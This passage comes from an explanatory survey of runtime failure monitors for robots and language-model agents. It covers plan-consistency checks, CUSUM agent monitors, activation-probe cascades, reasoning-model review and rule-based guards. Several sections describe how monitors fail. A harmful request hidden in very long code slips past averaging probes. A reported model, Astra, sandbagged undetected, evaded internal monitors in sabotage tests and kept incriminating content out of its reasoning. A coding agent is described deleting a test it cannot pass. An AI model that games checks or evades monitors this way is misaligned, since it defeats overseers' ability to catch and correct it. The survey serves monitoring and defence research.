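The stricter version, which flags only unseen transitions, did work for sudden changes. When the simulated attacker switched strategy, the monitor raised an alarm on the next step.

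### Robots whose plans contradict each other

Many learned robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 actions and replans after 8, the second half of one plan covers the same time steps as the first half of the next. When the policy is working well, the two plans should broadly match over those steps.

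Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a monitor called STAC. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples a batch of plans and measures the statistical distance between that batch and the previous one over the moments they both cover. It compares batches because a policy that samples its plans at random may pick either of two good ways around an obstacle, so a simple difference between two plans would be misleading. STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which the team set at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs.

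*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains the intuition behind STAC by comparing a policy that plans ahead to one with an internal model of how its actions affect the world. On this reading, STAC monitors prediction error, using forecasts from the robot's own policy.

STAC's results include some of the best evidence for watching behaviour rather than novelty. In one simulated task, two robots closed a box, and the researchers changed the box's size and proportions beyond anything in the training data. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with past ones raised a false alarm on every success. STAC raised no alarm on 93% of the successes and detected 99% of the failures.

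On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a novelty score did well because unfamiliar scenes and failures happened to coincide. STAC did better and was the only method whose average accuracy on successes and failures exceeded 90%.

STAC can miss failures in which the robot stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because its plans remain consistent from one step to the next. On tests made up mainly of such failures, STAC detected 44%. Agia and colleagues therefore also run a model that understands images and text to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detected 93% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate seven percentage points higher.

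On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, the video model 9, and the two together all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. These samples are small, and the team had calibrated STAC on only 10 successful runs.

Unlike CUSUM, STAC's running total also has no allowance k and no reset, so ordinary disagreement accumulates throughout the run. The threshold is close to the total for a complete successful run. If a run fails near the start, the alarm therefore sounds only after more disagreement has accumulated than in an entire normal run.

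Later work has tried thresholds that change during the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports better results than STAC from combining such a threshold with learned scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also varies the threshold over time, and adds that STAC tends to score a robot as uncertain when it commits to one of several valid options. Its monitor instead measures whether the sampled actions cluster around clear choices, however many there are. It raises an alarm only when the actions have been scattered and the observations unfamiliar over a short window of steps. The paper reports that this monitor predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five environments. Each group implemented the rival methods it tested against its own, so the ranking is less certain than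 STAC's weakness with consistent failures.

### Monitoring language-model agents

Language-model agents do not usually produce overlapping plans, so a monitor has to build its forecast from whatever the agent outputs. The most detailed test of this approach is in Dubey's single-author preprint of August 2026. It covers 2,823 episodes from three agent frameworks, run on three small open models and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. The preprint describes all the episodes as live runs against real tools in one passage, but gives the number with real tools as only 770 in another.

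The monitor forecasts with an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and never change. Only the final layer learns, by ordinary linear regression on healthy runs, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds. At each step, the monitor predicts the next step's measurements, divides the errors by their normal size and squares the largest. It averages the squared error over several random networks and feeds the result into CUSUM.

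The monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the model's uncertainty and the actions, and raises an alarm when any of them passes the threshold. This prevents an average over 43 measurements from hiding a change in four uncertainty measurements. The separate totals mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network did better than the random one when it had the same totals, though it took 68 seconds to fit.

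Scoring takes about 200 microseconds per step, and extracting the measurements takes about 700 more. Removing the uncertainty measurements did not change the AUROC, so the method can work with providers that do not expose them.

Dubey measured coverage by introducing faults into runs at known steps. The table shows the range of detection rates across up to nine sets of runs.

| Type of failure | Share detected |
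|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% (at least 55% on seven of nine sets) |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five sets |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in an agent's behaviour but poor at detecting errors in what the agent reads. Adding measurements of tool-result content raised its detection of corrupted content from under 30% to nearly 60%. It still misses a plausible wrong number, because nothing in the run distinguishes that number from a correct one.

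Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested missed slow goal drift, like that of the agent comparing suppliers. The forecast uses recent steps, so if the agent moves gradually off its task, each step is easy to predict from the last and CUSUM has no errors to add up. Adding up evidence helps only when each step's score reflects some part of the problem. Measuring how consistent a run is with itself detected slow drift, but only weakly. These results weaken the case for watching behaviour, since catching gradual drift is one of the main reasons to do it.

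#### Longer runs, larger gains

The advantage of adding up errors depends on how many steps remain after the fault. Dubey compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis distance computed separately for each step, using 1,002 episodes with introduced faults.

| Steps remaining after the fault | Gain in detection rate over the single-step detector |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

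This pattern fits quickest-change theory, in which small shifts take time to detect. The 1,002 episodes appear to include simulated ones whose signals Dubey designed, so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents. On two sets of short real episodes, a single-step detector had the higher AUROC, 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other. Neither detector caught 300 of the 1,002 faults.

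The same pattern explains why the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures in AFTraj-2K, the outside collection. It detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining after the agent went wrong, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis distance. But only 53 of the 771 failures had that many steps left, and 61% ended within three steps of going wrong.

Natural failures were also harder to detect than introduced ones. Of 30 runs in which Dubey introduced no faults and set the model to produce more varied text, 11 failed. The monitors caught one of three fabricated answers and ranked the failures no higher than healthy runs. Even after recalibration for this setting, 36% of healthy runs triggered false alarms. In seven of the 11 failures, the agent stopped without finishing, and a five-line check for an empty or incomplete final step caught all seven. Eleven failures are too few for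 a precise estimate, but they are a reason not to rely on the rates for introduced faults. The monitors also need recalibrating for each deployment.

#### Compared with a judge and with fixed checks

Dubey also had gemini-2.5-flash judge a labelled sample of 161 cases. The model detected 55% of the failures, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases where the agent's context had been corrupted. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases in the same set of runs, so the two methods complement each other.

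A cascade that calls the judge only on suspicious steps was less impressive. In simulation, it used about 6% of the calls needed to judge every step but recovered only 43% of the detections. Dubey had first estimated 82%, assuming the judge would catch 90% of failures.

Simple deterministic checks did better than the monitor on tasks where they applied. One check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call.

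| Method, on the same runs | Failures detected | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing the total and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results on these runs are biased in their favour. On 120 new runs, the two checks together still detected 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They require a task with a total to recompute and a known list of calls, so they cannot replace a general monitor for open-ended work.

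The rollback result depends on these checks too. Dubey rolled back and reran 55 runs with wrong answers. Simply trying again fixed 16% of them, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Giving it the check's detailed findings, which often included the correct total, did no better. Across all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct answer became wrong.

Because the checks flagged the runs, this success is weak evidence for the value of a CUSUM alarm. In a separate test of 25 runs with introduced faults, a retry followed each of the monitor's 21 alarms. The retries fixed only changes of goal, in four out of five cases. When a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result. The benefit in those cases was that looping agents stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

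#### Other agent monitors

Dubey describes three monitors that take related approaches. Trajectory Guard also learns only from normal behaviour, with an autoencoder that reads the agent's steps in order. PrefixGuard scores unfinished runs without calling a language model, but it trains on runs labelled with their outcomes. AgentForesight uses a seven-billion-parameter language model to audit every step, and Dubey does not claim to match its accuracy on AFTraj-2K. All three appeared before Dubey's preprint, so they don't test its findings.

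In Mittag and colleagues' experiments, averaging over 20 steps helped their detector more than the other components they measured, which is more independent support for adding up evidence. But their agents were simulated robots and game players, with episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps. In most AFTraj-2K failures, a monitor had three steps or fewer to work with.

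## The case for detectors trained on known harms

Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A programmer might raise the novelty score just by pasting in a log file from a machine nobody else uses. But a request for help breaking into a hospital's network can read much like an ordinary question about network security. Researchers who favour trained detectors therefore want the fast check to detect harm rather than novelty. To build one, a developer collects harmful and harmless examples, labels them, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart.

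Detectors trained on known harms are most useful when harmful and legitimate inputs are about the same subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind built to find requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble questions from people who defend networks, such as how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Both kinds are common in past traffic, so a novelty score can do little to separate them. A classifier trained on examples that security experts have labelled is more likely to tell them apart.

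### How an activation probe works

The detector is often an activation probe. The language model that it reads splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the token in its context. If xⱼ is the hidden state of token j at a chosen layer, a linear probe gives that token the score

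sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score above zero and harmless ones below. The language model itself does not change.

Developers usually label whole inputs, so the probe has to pool its token scores into a single score. The simplest way is to take the mean,

f = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

An attention probe takes a weighted mean instead. It learns a second list of weights, q, and gives token j the weight

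aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ),

so that f = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ. A token whose value of q · x is 2 higher than another's counts about seven times as much. Kramár and colleagues' attention probes combine several such weighted means, and first pass each hidden state through a small neural network. Whatever the pooling method, the monitor then compares f with a threshold.

A probe adds almost no computation because it reads hidden states that the language model already computes to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Attention probes also need little computation because they can keep two running sums, one of the weights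 and one of the weighted scores, and update both as each token arrives.

Most of this saving disappears when the developer cannot read the main model's hidden states. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) suggests running a small open model alongside the main model and probing the small one instead, but running a second model adds computation.

### The two-threshold cascade

A probe's extreme scores are usually more reliable than its intermediate ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system allows inputs that score τ₁ or below, flags those that score τ₂ or above, and sends the rest to a language model for classification.

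The method for choosing the thresholds starts by assuming that the language model judges every case. It then hands cases to the probe, working inwards from both ends of the score range. Each case handed over saves a call to the language model. It may add some error, but it can also remove error, because the probe is right about some cases that the language model gets wrong. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than either the probe or the language model alone.

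McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found the same effect with a different rule. They sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

A weakness of this design is that inputs the probe scores below τ₁ never reach the language model, so improving the language model would not help catch harmful inputs among them.

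### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and deliberately tested them on different kinds of data. The ordinary harmless requests in training came from one Google product, and those used to set thresholds and test the probes came from another. They set thresholds on requests unrelated to coding, then tested on coding requests. Other test sets contained harmless security questions, conversations that turned harmful over several turns, and inputs of up to about a million tokens.

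They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. By this measure, the probe they selected had a test error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model with a written instruction to look for cyberattacks, had an error of 2.04% and cost over 10,000 times as much to run. (Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperforms all the language models, but their main results put it at 2.50%, behind Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

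Both detectors missed 8.6% of the short attacks. The probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 14.1%, which supports the claim that labelled examples help with near misses. However, the probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Flash in a cascade that deferred about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone. They put its cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on everything. An appendix gives the deferral rate as about 3%, which fits that saving better, although the length of the deferred inputs also affects the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much firmer than the evidence for better accuracy.

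### Why long inputs defeat a probe

The study's main warning concerns harmful requests placed inside very long stretches of harmless code.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe that scores short windows and takes the highest | 3.0% | 1.2% |
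| Standard attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest single-token scores (20-head version) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The first two probes fail because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, while harmless tokens each score −1. In a 200-token message, the mean is (1,000 − 100) / 200 = 4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a million-token input, the same request gives a mean of about −0.999, nearly the same as the −1 that harmless text alone would score.

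Attention weights help, but not enough for a million-token input. Suppose q · x is 5 higher for each harmful token, which gives it 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens then have 99% of the total weight in the short message, for a score of about 9.9, but only 1.5% in the million-token input, for a score of about −0.84.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because the result is 10 at either length. But a longer input is more likely to contain a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, about 63% of harmless million-token inputs would trigger an alarm. A small per-step false-alarm rate causes the same problem in episodes with many steps.

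The redesigned probe is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest window's score. If the average were unweighted, a window with one stray token scoring 10 and nine tokens scoring −1 would score 0.1, while a window inside the harmful request would still score 10, so a threshold of 1 would separate them. CUSUM's reset to zero serves a similar purpose.

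Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states of million-token inputs did not fit in the training hardware's memory. The redesigned probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short examples. Kramár and colleagues compared many designs on these test sets before selecting one, so the chosen probe's 3% miss rate may be a slight underestimate.

The results for Flash-Lite show that a cascade's slow stage can have trouble with long inputs too. *LongGuard* (2026) measured a similar dilution inside six language-model safety classifiers. As harmless text around an unsafe passage grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the attention weight on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the input was lengthened by repeating the unsafe passage instead, the weight on unsafe text rose, so length alone did not cause the drop.

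This problem may especially affect agents, because they accumulate long records of documents and tool results. But Kramár and colleagues monitored only a model's inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag an agent partway through a task.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic uses a simpler cascade to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. When the score passes a single threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe still affects the decision after escalation. Unlike a probe in the two-threshold design, it can't flag an exchange without the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also runs a low-compute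 classifier first, but that classifier checks only whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users' answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Even if every flag were a false alarm, the system would have wrongly flagged one exchange in 2,000.

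The system needed about 40 times less computation than Anthropic's earlier design, which ran a single language-model classifier on every exchange. The probe probably accounts for only part of this reduction. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would cut computation about 18-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues report that an updated classifier had already cut the second stage's computation to a third. The system's flag rate was far below the 0.38% Anthropic had published for its first system, but slightly above the single classifier's 0.038%.

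### Harms that nobody labelled

A probe covers only harms that someone thought of in advance, much as the air taxi had no detector for birds. It may not even learn to detect those harms, since it can score well on its training data by picking up incidental features of the examples.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful questions and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections. On HarmBench, a collection they had not seen, they detected between 0% and 30.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language model and the training data.

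A further experiment suggests that this happened because the probes had learned the style of the harmful collections. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of questions but kept the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless questions, and flagged the rest. When the researchers rephrased a sample of the harmless questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Single words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives similar examples, in which most probes flagged people discussing strategy in a game.

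Supporters reply that a large language model's hidden states already represent a good deal about meaning, so a probe trained on varied enough examples can generalise beyond them. Fomin's experiments give this some support. He gathered 17 collections of harmful and harmless text and tested a probe on each one after training it on the other 16. His experiments and those of Wang and colleagues both used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and had three test collections in common.

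| Training data | HarmBench: harmful requests detected | AdvBench: harmful requests detected | Dolly: harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful and one harmless collection (Wang and colleagues) | 7.5% or 29.0% | 15.2% or 41.7% | 5.8% or 14.0% |
| 16 other collections (Fomin) | 42.8% | 90.8% | 0.4% |

(The paired figures are for two different harmful training collections.) The probe with broader training detected more harmful requests and raised fewer false alarms. The two studies differ in other ways, including the type of classifier, and some of Fomin's collections may resemble each other, which would make an unseen collection easier to classify. But the differences in their results are large, which suggests that much of the failure Wang and colleagues found came from narrow training data.

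Even with broader training, the probe still missed more than half of HarmBench. Its AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test data both include examples from every collection, but fell to 0.912 on unseen collections. Success on one model was also a poor predictor of success on another. With the same method, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one collection of attacks on agents, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Fomin tried seven standard ways of making classifiers generalise better, and none closed the gap.

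David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report a modest improvement from a different approach. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it, read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction so it does not affect the answer. Across three open models and nine unseen collections of attacks, this raised AUROC in 22 of 27 cases, and the largest average gain for any model was about four percentage points. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking whether the message was malicious, so the gain came mainly from the request to classify. Naming the harm helped at a strict false-alarm rate, however. Both authors work for Zenity, a security vendor, which was also Fomin's affiliation in his earlier paper.

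McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognise situations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. They then tested the probes on six outside collections of mostly real text. The probes ranked cases about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation, the best probe detected 43% of the serious cases and the best language model detected 55%. They conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users, but that a probe with a looser threshold can serve as a first filter.

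Most of these tests measure how well a probe recognises new examples of a harm that its developers had already defined. They provide little evidence about how well it would detect other kinds of harm. If an agent misreads a file name and deletes the wrong folder while carrying out an innocent request, a probe trained to find malicious requests can't be expected to flag the mistake. Developers can train another probe for such mistakes, but only after they have recognised the problem and collected examples. They may not need many. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly with 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probes would be used, although they were still trained to detect the same thing.

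## The case for slow review and fixed rules

A programming agent that can't make a test pass might delete the test. That is a failure if the user asked it to fix the code, but correct if the user asked it to clear out old tests. The command is the same in both cases, so a score computed from the agent's actions alone can't distinguish them. Some researchers therefore want decisions about what an agent may do to come from a reasoning model that reads the whole case, or from ordinary software that enforces a list, written in advance, of what the agent must never do, rather than from learned scores.

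### Review by a reasoning model

The reviewer is a language model that reads the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and, if the developer has access to it, the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. Its main advantage over a score is that it can check whether the user authorised an action. Whether emailing a customer list is unusual doesn't determine whether it is authorised, but the reviewer can look for the part of the request that allows it. Written reasoning makes this easier because it can contain direct evidence of a workaround, such as a statement that the agent couldn't fix the code and would remove the test instead.

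Small general-purpose models are not good at reviewing agents' work without special training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tested this on runs with flaws they had introduced themselves. They started with expert runs from an existing collection covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated household robots. After discarding about 8% as unsound, they chose a step in each remaining run, usually near the middle, and inserted one of three kinds of flaw:

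- a reasoning error or a wrong tool call, which made the task fail
- a loop or detour, which wasted steps without changing the outcome
- a reason to stop, such as a missing tool or a notice that the task was finished, which the agent then ignored

A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the flaw. The researchers had chosen the flawed step themselves, so they didn't need to label it by hand. They paired 31,742 flawed runs with the originals. People checked 500 examples and agreed with the location of the flaw in 94.5% of them.

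The table shows how four open models performed with instructions alone, and how one of them performed after training on these runs. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for flawed runs and sound runs.

| Model | Telling flawed runs from sound ones (macro-F1) | Finding and describing the flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
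| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B with training) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The training also helped on unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without any household-robot runs reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, almost as high as the 83.8% for the version trained with them. It was worse at finding the flawed step, scoring 38% compared with 53%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but the largest they tested had only eight billion parameters, so their results don't show how a frontier reasoning model would do. The second column may also exaggerate the benefit of training, because a correct answer had to share enough text with the reference description, and only the trained model had learned how those descriptions were worded. The study used complete runs, whereas a runtime monitor has to judge unfinished ones. It also did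 not test the reviewer's main advantage, because none of the three kinds of flaw was a competent action that the user hadn't authorised.

### What review costs

Each review requires a call to a language model, and the computation grows quickly if the reviewer rereads the whole run each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the agent takes 40 steps. A reviewer that rereads the record after every step reads 820,000 tokens in total, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. Reviewing every tenth step cuts this to 100,000 tokens, but a mistake at step 11 then goes unnoticed until step 20. TrajAD also runs at fixed intervals, so it has the same trade-off. For a vehicle or a drone, even the delay from one review can matter.

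Some developers accept the expense of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

The same document describes a threat to this kind of review. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

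Giving monitors more to read than a model's reasoning may not make up for the drop in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, according to the model's system card, "full-context monitorability" also fell at most output lengths.

New model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. A reviewer could still see from the actions that the agent had deleted the test, but it would have less evidence of why.

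### The Simplex architecture

Supporters of fixed rules want a guarantee that a language model can't give. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that language models make too many errors to enforce safety and may be too slow for driving or for medical robots. Ferrando would let language models translate requirements into rules and predict what might happen next, but insists that "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal". The monitor should ignore any prediction it can't verify and fall back on the rules.

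Control engineers have had a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, an advanced controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the system. A simpler baseline controller, certified in advance, can take over. A decision module, also certified, chooses between them.

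The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system breaks a safety limit. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't broken any safety limit, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can always keep the system within its limits. A common way to decide when to switch, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink this set by the most the state can change in one time step.

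For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its baseline controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The decision module checks ten times a second, and the advanced controller might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared between checks. In that tenth of a second, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The module should therefore switch to braking when the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

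This calculation doesn't depend on why the advanced controller is heading for the wall, or on whether the scene looks familiar. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected from the flight path that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, without needing to recognise that the pilot was unconscious.

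However, the guarantee depends on the engineers' model of the system. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 43.2 metres hits the wall at almost 14 metres per second. So a fixed rule can also fail under distribution shift, even though it has no training data. Engineers can allow for ice by assuming weaker brakes, but then the baseline controller takes over much earlier on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees of current versions of the design are only as good as the underlying safety calculations. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original version protects only against faults in the complex controller.

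Verifying the baseline controller in advance can also be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In its simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Software agents have no equivalent of a stopping distance, and nobody has a verified backup that can finish an arbitrary office task. But a monitor can still intervene just before an agent takes an action that is hard to undo, such as sending money.

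### Temporal rules for software agents

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. The rule "no payment before confirmation" looks like this:

(¬pay) W confirm

Here ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the condition on the left holds until the event on the right occurs. If the user never confirms, the agent must never pay. Software can turn this formula into a small monitor that stores only whether the user has confirmed.

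The formula has a gap, because one confirmation permits any number of payments. A stricter version requires a new confirmation after each payment:

((¬pay) W confirm) ∧ G(pay → X((¬pay) W confirm))

Here ∧ means "and", G means "at every step", → means "implies" and X means "from the next step". The table traces both versions over a run with two payments.

| Step | Event | First version | Stricter version |
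|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens an invoice | Waiting for confirmation | Waiting for confirmation |
| 2 | User confirms payment | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| 3 | Agent pays the invoice | Allows it, stays confirmed | Allows it, returns to waiting |
| 4 | Agent tries to pay another invoice | Allows it | Blocks it |

Neither version checks that the payee and amount match what the user confirmed. The monitor enforces only the rules its author wrote, so the author has to think of this check too.

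*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In one example, when the agent tries to make a bank transfer, the rule asks the user to approve the transfer if the recipient is outside the family. Other rules can stop the agent, take a preset action or have a language model re-examine the plan, so a rule can also serve as the fast stage before slow review. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

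The team wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky programming request, based on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the 750 requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, apparently because it leaves out 58 programs in two categories where the agent had not written the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found about one in six harmless. In simulated household tasks, rules stopped every hazardous action, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

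Writing rules takes work, so the team also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write some from examples. These caught 87% of risky programs that o1 had not seen. Some failures came from rules that were too narrow and protected the system files named in the examples but not similar ones. Others came from rules that were too broad, such as one for a household robot that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

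Fixed rules can also check results. Dubey's deterministic checks, for example, detected far more failures than the learned monitor on tasks with a total to recompute.

### Predicting when an agent will break a rule

A rule that only detects violations may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a fixed definition of an unsafe state with a statistical forecast. For a household robot, the unsafe state might be that the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The monitor reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on. It uses past runs to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

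Suppose that, with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, each step has a 60% chance of no change, a 30% chance that the robot turns the stove off and finishes, and a 10% chance that it leaves. Once out of the kitchen, it has an even chance of returning or of staying away too long. If u is the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state from the kitchen, and v is the same probability from outside it, then

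u = 0.6u + 0.1v and v = 0.5u + 0.5.

The solution is u = 0.14 and v = 0.57, so the probability of staying safe is 86% in the kitchen and 43% outside it. A monitor that requires at least 70% raises an alarm when the robot leaves the kitchen, while one that requires at least 90% raises it as soon as the stove is on, before the robot has done anything wrong.

The experiments show that this threshold matters. After an alarm, the monitor either stopped the household agent or added a warning to its instructions so that it could change its plan.

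| Response and required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most useful work. Warning the agent was a better compromise.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that their monitor, ProbGuard, warned of violations in simulated driving up to 38.7 seconds ahead. This was at a 70% threshold, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 30% it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds. The team learned each model from only 30 runs, but the statistical guarantee they describe requires at least 185. ProbGuard only partly follows the fixed-rules view. People decide what counts as unsafe,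 but the alarm depends on a learned score, a threshold, and the assumption that future runs will resemble past ones.

### How much a set of rules can cover

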